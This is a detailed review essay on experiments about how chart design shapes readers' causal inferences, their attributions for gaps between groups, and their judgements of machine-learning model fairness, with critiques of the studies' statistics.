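|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15, 20 | 10 points | 2.5 to 1 against a difference | −0.9 | 29% |
| 500 | 150, 200 | 10 points | 18 to 1 for a difference | 2.9 | 95% |

Delta p is the same in both rows, yet the small study is weak evidence for "no difference" and the large one is strong evidence for a difference. When the underlying rates are equal, a gap of five people between two groups of 50 is common, but a gap of 50 between two groups of 500 is not. The result also depends on the prior odds, so someone who began by giving the treatment a one-in-ten chance of working should end at about 4% after the small study and 67% after the large one.

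The answer also depends on which effects the second model allows. For preventive causes, Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that a treatment can only lower the disease rate, by an unknown proportion. The same data then give odds of about 1.2 to 1 against an effect in the small study and 46 to 1 for one in the large study. Under both versions, the small study provides weak evidence and the large study strong evidence, but the computed answer is correct only under the stated assumptions.

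The most important of those assumptions concerns how people came to be treated. The calculation uses only the four counts, which don't show this. If healthier people had chosen the treatment, the calculation would still give 18 to 1 for the large study. Attributing a difference in rates to the treatment requires random assignment or some other reason to think the groups were alike.

### Splitting votes between causal diagrams

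Kale, Wu and Hullman (2021) used this calculation in *Causal Support* to score chart readers. They recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk and asked them to act as analysts for a company testing treatments. Each data set gave the number of people who had received a treatment, who carried a gene known to cause the disease, and who had fallen ill. In Experiment 1, readers divided 100 votes between two diagrams. Both had an arrow from the gene to the disease, and one also had an arrow showing that the treatment prevented the disease. The researchers told readers to assume that no other explanation was possible.

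Each participant saw one of five displays:

- A text table with four cells, one for each combination of treatment and gene, giving the number ill out of the total.
- Icon arrays in the same layout, with one dot per person, filled in for those who were ill.
- Bar charts in the same layout, showing how many people were ill and well.
- Bars that could be regrouped. Clicking on a heading merged or split the data by treatment or gene.
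- Cross-filtered bars, as on many business dashboards. Three small charts showed treatment, gene and disease separately, and clicking on a bar in one redrew the others for those people only.

The researchers generated the data by computer. They varied the chance that the treatment prevented a case of disease (0, 10, 20 or 40%) and the number of people (100, 500, 1,000 or 1,500), which gave 16 conditions. Participants earned $2, plus 25 cents each time their votes came within five points of the computed answer. They received no feedback during the task. The analysis included 408 of the 548 people recruited.

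The researchers measured sensitivity by converting votes to log odds and plotting them against the computed log odds. A slope of 1 means that readers' beliefs change exactly as much as the evidence warrants, and a slope of 0 means that they ignore the evidence. In the worked example, a hypothetical reader with a slope of 0.3 would give the treatment 43 votes after the small study and 70 after the large one, where the computed answers are 29 and 95.

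The slopes were far below 1 for every display, and no chart, static or interactive, was reliably better than the text table. The only reliable difference was that people who never clicked on their cross-filtered bars had slopes near zero, which is unsurprising because those charts show no relation between treatment and disease until someone clicks. People who clicked did better, but they chose to click, so they may also have been the more careful participants.

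Being able to regroup the bars did not help either. People who regrouped them did slightly worse than those who left the chart alone, although the difference was not reliable. This may be because they grouped the data by gene almost as often as by treatment, according to the interaction logs, and only grouping by treatment bears directly on the question. In the rating experiments, the number of groups in a chart changed how strong a relation looked, but here control over the grouping helped only people who already knew which comparison they needed.

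### Sample size and the limits of the score

Readers of static bars, regroupable bars and even icon arrays, which draw every person as a dot, were less sensitive to the evidence when samples were large. This is a mistake because, as in the worked example, a 10-point gap among 1,000 people deserves much more confidence than the same gap among 100. Drawing on earlier research, Kale and colleagues suggest that people may underestimate large numbers in charts, or may be unwilling to commit themselves however much data they have.

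The scoring method may exaggerate the problem. Evidence for a real effect grows quickly with the number of people. When a treatment prevents 40% of cases and the sample is 1,500, the computed odds in favour of a real effect are typically well over a million to one. Someone who gives a real effect 99 of 100 votes has expressed odds of 99 to 1. That answer is sensible and would earn the bonus, but on the log scale it falls far short of the computed odds.

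Evidence against an effect grows slowly as samples get larger. If exactly 35% of people fell ill in both groups of 500, the odds against a difference would be only about 13 to 1, which readers can easily express with 100 votes. This may partly explain why readers seemed to respond more to evidence against an effect than to evidence for one, which Kale and colleagues attribute to the way people weigh evidence.

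The payments show that the scale can't be the whole explanation. Participants in Experiment 1 earned $2.50 on average, which implies that they came within five points of the computed answer on about two of the 18 data sets they saw. Many of their answers were therefore well off on the ordinary 0 to 100 scale too. Some of this error was probably due to carelessness. The researchers had planned to drop anyone who gave fewer than 50 votes to the more likely explanation on either of two very clear data sets, but that rule would have removed 48% of the sample. They instead used only the easier of the two checks, which removed 26%.

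An earlier experiment suggests that people understand sample size when the task draws attention to it. Griffiths and Tenenbaum gave 20 people from the MIT community nine cards describing laboratory studies and asked them to rank the studies by how likely the chemical seemed to switch on a gene. In three of the studies, the gene was active in half of the injected mice and none of the uninjected mice, with 4, 20 or 50 mice in each group. Seventeen of the 20 people ranked these three by size, with the largest study as the most convincing. When the gene was active in no mouse in either group, 16 of 20 ranked the largest study as the strongest evidence against the chemical having an effect.

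The two studies had very different participants and tasks. Those 20 people could compare studies of different sizes side by side, whereas Kale and colleagues' participants saw one data set at a time and had to notice its size for themselves. A designer who wants readers to take account of sample size could test whether adding a second, smaller study for comparison works better than drawing more dots.

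Readers also gave the treatment too few votes when the evidence was evenly balanced and they should have split their votes 50–50. This happened with every display except cross-filtered bars, and the shortfall reached 20 points with icon arrays. In the breakfast study, by contrast, average agreement with causal claims was well above the midpoint for every display. The difference may come from the question, because readers dividing votes saw a "no effect" diagram as an alternative, while readers rating a single causal sentence were shown none.

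### Detecting a second cause

Experiment 2 used the same five displays but gave readers a harder task. There was now no doubt that the treatment worked, and readers divided their votes among four diagrams, which showed the gene having no effect, causing the disease, stopping the treatment from working, or doing both. The researchers recruited 703 people and analysed the answers of 519. Each judged 18 data sets, which covered either 100 or 1,000 people, and completed one attention check.

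Slopes were again closer to 0 than to 1, and no display was reliably better than the text table. Readers were again more sensitive with the smaller samples, except when they used cross-filtered bars. When the evidence was balanced, readers should have given 25 votes to the diagram in which the gene did both, but they gave it fewer with every display except the text table. Judging by bonus payments, the average participant came close to the computed answer on about four of the 19 data sets.

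In the data Kale and colleagues generated, the gene changed how well the treatment worked but did not affect who received it. Epidemiologists call this effect modification. Kale and colleagues call this diagram "confounding", but a confounder would also influence who gets treated. Experiment 2 therefore shows how well readers detect a second cause that interferes with the first, but not whether they would notice a confounder that made a useless treatment look effective.

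At the end, participants described how they had used the charts. Of the 284 who gave an informative answer, 79% described a sound way of judging whether the gene caused disease, and 59% a sound way of judging whether it blocked the treatment. Only 29% mentioned sample size. Many participants evidently knew which cells to compare but still drew conclusions far from the computed answer. If so, clearer charts would solve only part of the problem, because readers would still have to decide how confident the difference they see should make them.

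Kale and colleagues propose, but did not test, software that shows what the data would look like if each explanation were true, next to the actual data, so that readers don't have to imagine it. They acknowledge that causal support can't protect analysts from explanations they never considered. The computed answer ranks only the listed diagrams, so a reader who suspected an unlisted explanation would score badly even if the suspicion was right.

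### Displays with a matched comparison group

Readers may struggle partly because of what a chart leaves out. Griffiths and Tenenbaum describe a doctor who treats 20 patients for a rare illness and sees all of them recover. With no untreated patients for comparison, causal support is 1.29, or odds of about 3.6 to 1. If 20 untreated patients all remain ill, causal support rises to 23.32, or odds of more than ten billion to one. Dashboards often leave readers without such a comparison, because filtering the data to one group hides everyone else.

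Counterfactual displays restore a comparison group that filtering removes. They are different from counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have changed a model's decision. In *Improving Visualization Interpretation Using Counterfactuals* (2021), Kaul, Borland and colleagues present CoFact, a prototype of such a display. A user might filter a data set to people who are active on social media and look at how happy they are. CoFact then measures how far each inactive person is from the active group on the other variables, such as age, and averages those distances. The closest half of the inactive people become the "counterfactual" group, and the chart shows the outcome for the active people, this matched group and everyone else.

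If the active people are unhappy and the matched inactive people are equally unhappy, something other than social media probably explains the unhappiness. If the matched people are much happier, social media may still explain it. The researchers scored the difference between the two groups' outcomes from 0 to 1, and called a filter weak if it scored 0.40 or less and strong if it scored 0.60 or more.

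In their user study, 15 people saw the matched group and 15 saw only the filtered group and everyone else. They worked through up to eight questions about house prices, COVID-19 policy and criminal defendants, and rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that the filter variable influenced the outcome. For weak filters, confidence averaged 3.26 with the matched group and 4.32 without it. For strong filters it was about the same, at 5.17 and 5.13. (The paper prints the second of these as 4.63, which is the bottom of its own confidence interval.)

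The largest change came when participants who had not seen the matched group answered two questions again with it displayed. Their confidence that a high violence-risk score influenced rearrest within two years fell from 5.33 to 3.13. Their confidence about the effect of a defendant's sex, which the software classed as a strong influence, did not change significantly. Everyone repeated the questions in the same order, right after the researchers introduced the new feature, so some of the drop may reflect participants guessing what the researchers wanted.

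A more basic problem is that the study scored judgements against information that the display itself provided. It counted a filter as weak when the matched group's outcome resembled the filtered group's, and half of the participants could see that resemblance on the screen. The study shows that people notice the matched group and adjust their confidence accordingly. It can't show that their new judgements were closer to the real causes, because nobody knew those independently. A later overview by members of the same team, *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations*, says that users became better at identifying spurious correlations, which is more than this design can establish.

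The follow-up with 32 people, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference*, was designed to measure correctness instead of confidence. Besides the improvement on broad "what if" questions, it found a difference in memory. About ten minutes after the tasks, people recalled an average of 1.78 data sets from displays with a matched group, 0.69 from displays with an unmatched comparison and 0.38 from displays with no comparison. The reported test can't be right as printed, because an F value of 1.12 is inconsistent with a p-value below 0.0001. The displays with a matched group also had three charts instead of one or two, and people spent longer on them, either of which could have improved recall.

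The researchers say that they had no true causal answers to compare with, and that it is unclear whether participants were judging correlation or causation. They see a conflict between their results and Kale and colleagues' finding that charts are no better than tables. But Kale and colleagues changed only the form of the information, while the counterfactual studies added information about which of the excluded people resembled the group of interest. A text table with an extra row for the matched group might work just as well, but neither team has tried it.

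### When the matched group misleads

A comparison between matched groups can mislead if the groups are poorly matched. Suppose breakfast has no effect on grades, and 1,000 students divide equally into organised ones, with an average GPA of 3.5, and disorganised ones, with an average of 3.0. If 80% of the organised students and 20% of the disorganised ones eat breakfast, breakfast eaters will average 3.4 and the others 3.1, a gap due entirely to organisation.

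Suppose the data set also records how organised each student is, and CoFact matches on it. Only 100 of the 500 students who skip breakfast are organised, but the software selects the closest 250, so the other 150 are disorganised. The matched group averages 3.2, which leaves a gap of 0.2 even though the true effect is zero. The follow-up study instead selected as many people from outside the group of interest as there were in it. In this example, that rule would select all 500 students who skip breakfast and remove none of the gap. Both rules produce a "counterfactual" group even when the data contain too few good matches, and the chart looks the same whether or not there are enough.

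Matching on the wrong variable can also mislead. If a display of the London crime data compared hot and cool days with equal numbers of people outside, it would hide any effect that heat has by bringing people outside, and the software might class heat as a weak influence. In Kaul and colleagues' own example, the software matches people on "overall well-being" when the outcome is happiness, which would make the groups look alike almost by definition.

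A different error arises when both variables influence the one used for matching. A diagram in the overview shows social media use and happiness each affecting how many friends people have at work. Suppose both increase that number and neither affects the other. Among people with the same number of work friends, those who use social media less will tend to be happier, so a matched comparison would make social media look harmful. The data alone often can't show which diagram is right, so someone has to use knowledge of the subject to choose which variables to match on. CoFact matches on all of them by default.

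An unmeasured confounder is the hardest case. If the school never recorded how organised its students were, the software would match on the variables it had, such as age or travel time. If those variables are unrelated to organisation, the matched group still averages 3.1 and the full gap of 0.3 remains. A careful reader would then have a new reason to believe that breakfast raises grades, having seen that similar students who skipped it got lower grades. Participants in the CoFact study remained highly confident when the matched group differed clearly from the filtered one, as it does here.

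Several of those participants asked how the software decided who counted as similar, and wanted to choose the variables themselves. Listing the matched variables beside the chart would at least let readers look for missing ones. The rating experiments suggest that readers will do this mostly when the result contradicts what they already believe.

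## Experiments with charts of differences between groups of people

Many charts compare groups of people by pay, test scores or health. Readers who see a gap tend to look for its cause, and the cause they infer affects whether they think the gap is fair. For example, many people will accept that one group of restaurant staff earns more than another if its members work harder, but the same people may not accept it if the higher earners happen to work in a busier restaurant.

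Psychologists distinguish personal attributions, which explain an outcome by people's own traits, from external attributions, which explain it by their circumstances. Designer Eli Holder's *Nightingale* article *Unfair Comparisons* uses explanations like these to introduce deficit thinking, the belief that a group does worse because of its own failings. Holder argues that well-meant charts of inequality can encourage this belief.

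### How a small gap can look like two kinds of people

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people take a test. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, but one group averages 50 and the other 55. If one person is picked at random from each group, the difference between their scores averages 5 points with a standard deviation of about 28 (20 × √2), so the person from the higher-scoring group has the higher score only about 57% of the time. About 40% of the lower-scoring group score above the other group's average, and group membership accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in scores.

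The same results can look very different depending on what the chart shows.

| Display | Lower group | Higher group |
|---|---|---|
| Bars on an axis that starts at 45 | 5 units tall | 10 units tall |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 48.8 to 51.2 | 53.8 to 56.2 |
| 95% prediction interval for one person | 10.8 to 89.2 | 15.8 to 94.2 |

On the truncated axis, one bar is twice as tall as the other, although the averages differ by a tenth. The confidence intervals, which show how precisely the study measured each average, are clearly separated. The prediction intervals, which cover about 95% of individual people, overlap almost completely.

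With 10,000 people in each group, the confidence intervals shrink to about 0.4 points on either side of the average, while the prediction intervals stay the same. A reader who mistakes a confidence interval for the range of people's scores will think the groups are more distinct in a larger study, even though the scores overlap just as much.

### Personal and external explanations

Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, ran four experiments on whether the form of a chart affects which explanation readers accept. They showed online workers charts of differences in social outcomes between groups. Some charts, such as bar charts and dot plots with one dot for each average, hid the variation within each group. Others, such as prediction intervals and jitter plots, emphasised it. Jitter plots draw many individual dots, scattered sideways so that they don't overlap. Participants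 then rated their agreement with personal and external explanations for the gap.

People agreed more with the personal explanations when the chart hid the variation than when it emphasised it. This fits the earlier finding that causal ratings were higher when a chart reduced the data to a few groups, but this result is about which cause readers would accept.

None of these charts can show why the groups differ. A 5-point gap could arise because the higher group studied more, or because its school had better teachers who added 5 points to everyone's score. Either cause could produce the same averages and spread, and so the same bars, intervals and dots. Readers who agree with "they worked harder" are going beyond the data, as are readers who agree with "they had a busier restaurant". The experiments therefore measure only how far a display moves readers between explanations.

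Seeing the spread gives readers a good reason to reject one personal explanation, that the lower group as a whole lacks some ability, because 40% of its members beat the other group's average. It gives them no reason to rule out a small average difference in effort. Readers who responded to a jitter plot by rejecting all personal explanations would therefore have gone too far, though this mistake may be less harmful than the opposite one.

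Holder and Xiong describe their result as a change in stereotyping, which is a somewhat stronger claim than participants' ratings support. A reader can agree that one group worked harder in a particular case without believing that the other group is lazy by nature. To show that stereotyping changed, researchers would need to ask what readers expect of a new member of the group, or of the same group in a different setting.

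### Intervals for averages and intervals for individuals

Part of the problem is that readers mistake a precisely estimated average for a sign that the people in a group are similar. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested this directly in two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis plans published in advance. Unlike the attribution ratings, their questions had correct answers.

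Participants imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther across ice, for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. The standard deviation was 15.3 metres for both. The overlap is almost the same as in the test-score example, so the special boulder wins 57% of the time. This raises the expected winnings by 17.5 Ice Dollars, so someone interested only in average winnings should pay no more than that to rent it.

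The first experiment recruited 2,400 US workers on Mechanical Turk. Each saw the averages with either 95% confidence intervals on an axis from 99 to 105 metres or 95% prediction intervals on an axis from 70 to 130 metres. The researchers excluded people who didn't say the standard boulder would win half the time, which left 1,743, but report similar results with everyone included.

On average, people who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time and offered 80 Ice Dollars for it. Those who saw prediction intervals estimated 67% and offered 50. The difference between the two win estimates is very large by the usual standards (Cohen's d = 1.29). Readers who saw prediction intervals still overestimated the benefit and offered almost three times what the boulder was worth.

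Hofman and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with text. Half the participants read a caption that described both kinds of interval, whichever one the chart showed. The caption reduced the difference in estimated chances of winning from a d of 1.29 to 0.40, and the offers moved closer together, to 72 and 54, but people still gave extra weight to the interval they could see.

In the second experiment, the researchers tested two changes to the chart. One kept the confidence intervals but widened the axis to run from 70 to 130 metres. The other was an animation, called a hypothetical outcome plot, that showed one random slide from each boulder per frame, at 2.5 frames per second, so viewers could see how often the special boulder won. Of another 2,400 recruits, 1,830 passed the same check.

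The average offers for the special boulder were 88 Ice Dollars with ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the stretched axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation. Stretching the axis removed about half of the difference in offers between confidence intervals and prediction intervals. It only slightly changed people's estimates of how often the special boulder would win, so the cut axis can't be the whole problem.

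The most likely reason is that people read the confidence interval as the range of outcomes. At the end, participants placed 100 balls into bins to show how far 100 slides would go with each boulder. They got the averages about right with every display. But those who had seen confidence intervals produced distributions with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, when the true value was 15.3. Those who had seen prediction intervals or the animation slightly overestimated it, at about 17.5 metres. Underestimating the spread in the same way would make two overlapping groups of people look like two separate types.

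Confidence intervals also made readers less sensitive to real differences. One boulder won 57% of the time, and a much better one won 76%. People who saw confidence intervals gave the better boulder an average estimate only 3 points higher, partly because many had already answered close to 100% for the weaker one. With prediction intervals or the animation, the average estimate was 10 points higher, about half of the true difference.

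Hofman and colleagues' experiment used boulders rather than people, and they only speculate that the same error could reinforce stereotypes. Together with Holder and Xiong's results, their findings make it plausible that a chart of averages makes people within a group seem alike, which in turn makes a personal explanation more attractive. To test this, researchers would have to measure both steps in the same readers, for instance by asking them to draw each group's distribution before they rate the explanations.

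### Experts and the prevalence of the misleading display

Hofman and colleagues had recruited only lay people and left open whether scientists would make the same mistake. Zhang, Heck and colleagues tested this in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (2023), with three preregistered experiments on medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same findings with the uncertainty of the average, the variability of individual outcomes, or both. Even these experts could significantly overestimate treatment effects when they saw only the uncertainty of the average. Showing both made their judgements more accurate and, on average, did not change their other impressions of the findings.

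Showing both intervals suits charts of group gaps because each interval is needed for a different question. A pay audit tests whether women earn less than men on average, so it needs the confidence interval. An employer wondering what a particular applicant will be like needs the interval that shows the spread between individuals.

Scientific journals mostly show only the uncertainty in the mean, not the spread of individuals. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite editorial advice* (2018) examined papers in two physiology and pharmacology journals and found that about 80% of those with error bars used the standard error of the mean. A bar of one standard error on each side is about half as long as a 95% confidence interval, so readers who mistake it for the spread of individuals will underestimate that spread even more than they would with a confidence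 interval. The share of papers using standard errors had barely changed in the four years after the journals advised authors to improve their statistical reporting.

### Displays that show the spread

The simplest way to keep readers from treating an average as a border between good and bad is to draw the individual values. In *Visualized averages produce polarized sentiment*, a conference poster, Wilmer, Awrang Zeb and colleagues (2025) asked people how happy they would be with various scores. When the graph showed an average, happiness changed disproportionately between scores just below and just above it, compared with equal steps elsewhere. The effect disappeared when the graph showed the full range of individual values instead. They found the same pattern in eight areas, including education and health.

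However, those graphs showed individual values instead of the average, so the researchers had also removed the border. A chart of group differences usually has to show the averages, because its subject is the gap between them. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested four displays of spread, each with and without marks for the averages. Adding the averages made people's estimates and decisions slightly more biased, as if they were paying less attention to the spread. The displays that gave the least biased estimates did not lead to the best decisions.

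Leaving out the average may do less harm than designers fear. In *The Paradox of Certainty*, Wang, Brady and two colleagues asked 157 undergraduates to judge averages from four kinds of graph. Answers were least accurate for bar graphs, which mark the average, and more accurate for two displays of individual points with no average marked. One possible reason is a known bias in which people think values inside a bar are more likely than values equally far above its top. Hofman and colleagues avoided bars because of this bias. In a chart of group scores, it would lead readers to underestimate how many members of the lower group do better than its average.

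Some outcomes have no individual spread to draw, because each person either has the outcome or doesn't. To work around this for death rates from heart and liver disease, Holder and Padilla (2024) showed variation between US states in *Must Be a Tuesday*. They compared ordinary bar charts with charts that gave the same overall rates but added annotations and a dot for each state, so that readers could see how much a group's rate varied from place to place. Some charts labelled the groups with letters and others by race.

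The chart with the states reduced personal attributions significantly more than the bars did. Both designs increased readers' sense of their own vulnerability, their intention to act and their support for policies to help. This somewhat eases the worry that drawing attention to the spread will make people care less about the gap. But viewers from marginalised communities described the charts as emotionally taxing, an effect that ratings of explanations would not measure.

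The study doesn't isolate the effect of seeing variation. Dots for states suggest that place matters, which is itself an external explanation, and the annotations could also have led readers toward external explanations. A chart with equally scattered dots for something less suggestive, such as random subsamples of patients, would separate the effect of variation from the effect of what the dots represent. Holder worked on both attribution studies, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

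### Model outcomes by sex or race

None of these experiments showed readers a model's output, so applying their results to a dashboard that reports a model's scores or decisions by sex or race is an inference. The result most likely to carry over is that readers mistake a precise estimate of a group's average for similarity among its members. Banks and hospitals score so many people that the confidence intervals around group averages are very narrow. If 100,000 men and 100,000 women had the scores in the earlier example, each interval would extend only about 0.12 points from the average, and women's and men's scores would look like two separate values.

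Showing individual scores instead could create the opposite problem. Suppose women's scores average 50 and men's 55, both with a standard deviation of 20, and the bank approves everyone who scores at least 70. It will approve about 16% of women and 23% of men, so women's approval rate is 30% lower. At a cut-off of 90, the rates are 2.3% and 4.0%, so women's rate is over 40% lower. A jitter plot would show two clouds of dots that overlap almost entirely, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model treats the groups almost equally. A display that discourages stereotypes about applicants might therefore make an unequal model look fairer. Adding a line at the cut-off and the share of each group above it should reduce that risk, but this too needs testing.

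Women's lower scores on a dashboard could reflect how they have managed their money, circumstances such as lower pay, or a fault in the model, which might have learned from past decisions that were biased against women. Holder and Xiong asked about only the first two kinds of cause. A better chart that moved readers from blaming applicants to blaming circumstances would still leave the model unexamined, so a test of such a dashboard should cover all three.

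Designers might also copy the state dots by plotting a model's approval rate at each branch of a bank. The rates at small branches would mislead readers because they vary by chance. If women had a 45% chance of approval at every branch and each branch had 25 female applicants, about a third of branches would show a rate below 35% or above 55%. Readers could easily take that scatter as evidence that location affects the decision, replacing one unsupported causal conclusion with another.

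## Experiments on how fair a model looks

The experiments on group gaps asked readers about people, but a bank or court also needs to know what people think of its model. Researchers have asked participants which facts a model may use, which of two models they would trust with money, and whether a model had treated them fairly. Most of these questions have no correct answer, so the results can show that a display changes opinions about a model but not that it improves them.

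### Which inputs people accept

In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked 80 Americans, recruited online, to decide what information two models should be allowed to use. One model would predict whether a defendant would commit another crime, and the other whether a borrower would fail to repay a loan. Participants considered five inputs for each model. Two were demographic (age, broken down by sex, race or region), two bore directly on the prediction (such as the number of past convictions or the size of the loan), and one was an irrelevant check (such as a defendant's height).

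For each input, people explored the records, decided whether to include it, and rated how fair including it would be from 0 to 100. Half saw the records as a scatterplot, and half read a text summary that divided them into three groups. The researchers excluded five people who answered both comprehension questions wrongly and analysed the other 75.

Compared with a scatterplot, text multiplied the odds that people would accept a demographic input to the lending model by an estimated 0.44 (e to the power of −0.82). The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If 60% of people accepted an input after seeing a scatterplot, about 40% would accept it after reading the text. For inputs about the loan itself, text multiplied the odds by about 2.2, which would raise acceptance from 50% to 68%. The table gives the multiplier for each type of input, calculated from the published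 coefficients.

| Type of input | Odds of acceptance with text, relative to scatterplot: lending | The same for reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic (age) | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Directly relevant (loan size, past convictions) | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Irrelevant check (weight, height) | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The column for reoffending is less certain because it relies on a difference between the two scenarios that was not statistically significant. The figure of 0.44 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to just under 1. There is much stronger evidence that text affects demographic and directly relevant inputs differently (p < 0.001).

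Van Berkel and colleagues conclude that text made people more likely to accept an input. This may be true on average, but in the lending scenario text made people less likely to accept demographic inputs, which are the most likely to raise worries about discrimination. The researchers suggest that text increased acceptance because scatterplots showed differences between groups more clearly. If so, people should have been more suspicious of demographic inputs when they saw scatterplots, but in the lending scenario they were less suspicious.

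As in the first breakfast experiment, the text also summarised the data, so the results can't separate the effect of words from the effect of aggregation. The lending records also lacked ages, so the researchers made them up by rescaling borrowers' incomes to a range of 18 to 86. Anyone who judged "age" by its pattern in the data was therefore looking at rescaled income.

The researchers also concluded that scatterplots lower perceived fairness, but they tested the effect of the display only on the yes-or-no choices. They analysed the fairness ratings by education, gender and skill at reading graphs. The display probably affected the ratings too, because the two measures are closely related. Inputs that people accepted had an average rating of 76.9, and inputs that they rejected averaged 25.0.

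Some displays also split the records by what had happened to each person. For the reoffending model, showing who had committed another crime roughly halved the odds that people would accept a demographic input (odds ratio about 0.47), but for lending the split made no clear difference. People who saw scatterplots split this way were the least confident in their decisions, and one called the graphs "incredibly difficult for me to decipher".

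### Choosing between an even-handed model and a biased one

In the investment experiments by Gaba and colleagues, the biased model always earned more on average than the even-handed one. The table shows how often people chose the even-handed model.

| Experiment | People analysed | Display | Chose the even-handed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,326 | Text | 49.8% |
| 1 | | Bars | 34.8% |
| 2 | 410 | Text, in eight wordings | 41.0% |
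| 2 | | Bars, in four styles | 42.7% |
| 3 | 209 | Bars with no warning | 38.0% |
| 3 | | Bars with a warning on the biased model | 54.2% |
| 3 | | Bars with a warning on the even-handed model | 25.4% |

In Experiment 1, the even-handed model led by 15 points more with text than with bars. The researchers' regression, as they describe it, counts every choice separately, which overstates the evidence because one person's 48 choices tend to resemble each other. Even in the worst case, where every participant made the same choice in all 48 rounds and so counts only once, the margin of error on the difference between text and bars would be between 5 and 6 points. A 15-point difference would still be much too large to be due to chance.

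The choices are harder to interpret, because much of what looks like a preference for fairness in this experiment is self-interest. If the biased model pays men 40% and the even-handed one pays them 50%, a man who cares only about his own money will choose the even-handed one. When people invested for themselves, 59.0% chose the even-handed model if the other model paid their own gender less, and 21.7% chose it if the other model paid their gender more.

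Self-interest can't explain the whole effect of text, because people also chose the even-handed model more often with text when the biased model favoured their own gender and choosing fairly cost them (imaginary) money. In their written reasons, some participants had worked out the gap between men's and women's returns, while others had looked for the model that paid their own gender most. The second approach was more common among people who saw bars. This fits both the ease-of-computation and the salience explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. Two researchers sorted the written reasons, but each handled a different half, so nobody checked how often they would have agreed.

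Women chose the even-handed model more often than men did (48.7% vs. 35.9%). In the study of model inputs, women also gave lower fairness ratings than men (52.9 vs. 65.3 out of 100). A company that tests a display mainly on men may therefore overestimate how fair its model will look to everyone else.

The charts had no bar for participants who identified as neither men nor women. In the conditions where participants invested for themselves, the 93 people in this group chose the even-handed model 64.6% of the time, compared with 56.0% for women and 41.5% for men. Some said they were indifferent because the records didn't include anyone like them. The researchers regard this omission as a flaw in their design, and any dashboard that reports only two genders would have the same flaw.

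### The second experiment reversed the result

Experiment 2 tested whether the first result depended on a particular chart style or wording. Half of the participants saw bar charts, some horizontal or in blue and pink, and half read text in one of several wordings. Style and wording made little difference, but the advantage for text found in the first experiment disappeared. Participants chose the even-handed model slightly more often with bar charts than with text.

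Gaba and colleagues reply that the two experiments don't contradict each other. Experiment 1 covered a wide range of returns, while Experiment 2 used only two levels of bias, and they argue that comparing a summary of the whole range with two points on it is invalid.

The reply is partly right, because an average over many cases need not hold in each one. However, it implies that the advantage of text depends on the numbers displayed, which weakens the abstract's general claim that people value fairness more when they read about it in text. The researchers took the two levels from the range in Experiment 1, so they could have compared text with bars at those levels in the larger data set, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

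Chance could easily account for the 1.8-point lead for bars. With about 205 people reading each format, the margin of error is at most about 10 points either way, which still rules out a 15-point lead for text at these two levels.

The two levels also differ in whether the biased model left anyone worse off. At the lower level, the biased model returned 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, while the even-handed model returned 50% to both. Everyone would earn more from the biased model, and only 25.7% of choices went to the even-handed one. At the higher level, the biased model returned 35% and 85%, so one gender lost out, and 58.0% of choices went to the even-handed model. The even-handed model is fairer by demographic parity at both levels. But someone who prefers 55% and 65% to 50% each may have noticed the gap and accepted it because nobody was worse off.

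### Counting resamples as participants

The statistical tests in Experiments 2 and 3 have a more serious problem. The researchers used bootstrap resampling, which estimates how much a result would vary if they repeated the study with different people. For each combination of conditions, they created 100 new samples of the original size by drawing participants at random from their own sample, putting each one back before drawing the next. They then calculated the percentage who chose the even-handed model in each new sample.

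Gaba and colleagues treated each of the 100 resampled percentages for each combination of conditions as an observation in an F test, which compares the differences between conditions with the variation within them. The usual practice is to look at how widely the 100 results vary. Experiment 2 had 96 combinations (12 displays, 4 sets of returns and 2 genders), so its test had 9,600 observations from 410 people. Experiment 3 had 48 combinations, so its test had 4,800 observations from 209 people.

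More observations make it easier to get a significant result from an F test. If the researchers had drawn 1,000 resamples for each combination instead of 100, their F values would have been about ten times as large, with no extra participants. In *When is Enough Enough?*, Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026) describe the same problem in computer simulations, where researchers can make almost any difference significant by running the program enough times.

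This is why a difference of 1.8 points in Experiment 2 had an F value of 451 and a p-value below 0.001. The standard errors have the same fault. The paper gives 0.07 percentage points for bars and 0.05 for text, which is far too precise for a few hundred people. These p-values and standard errors are no use for predicting how a new group of participants would behave, but the percentages are still a fair summary of what people chose.

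### Bias warnings

In Experiment 3, the researchers added the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above one of the two bar charts. Each participant saw some pairs with no warning, some with the warning above the biased model's chart, and some with it above the even-handed model's chart.

A correct warning raised the share of choices going to the even-handed model by 16 percentage points, and a false one cut it by 13. The paper's F test can't show how reliable these changes are, but both are larger than the margin of error of about 9 points from a rough calculation that counts each of the 209 people once in each condition.

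The false warning is the more worrying result because the bars beside it showed equal returns for men and women. Some people may have believed the warning without looking at the bars. Others may reasonably have assumed that its writer knew about some unfairness the chart left out. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but a company that mislabels a model can't count on readers to notice.

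Gaba and colleagues also say that a correct warning on a bar chart worked even better than the text in Experiment 1 (54.2% against 49.8%). They had just called this kind of comparison between experiments invalid, and Experiment 3 used the same two levels of bias as Experiment 2. To find out whether a warning works better than text, they would have to show both to people choosing between the same models.

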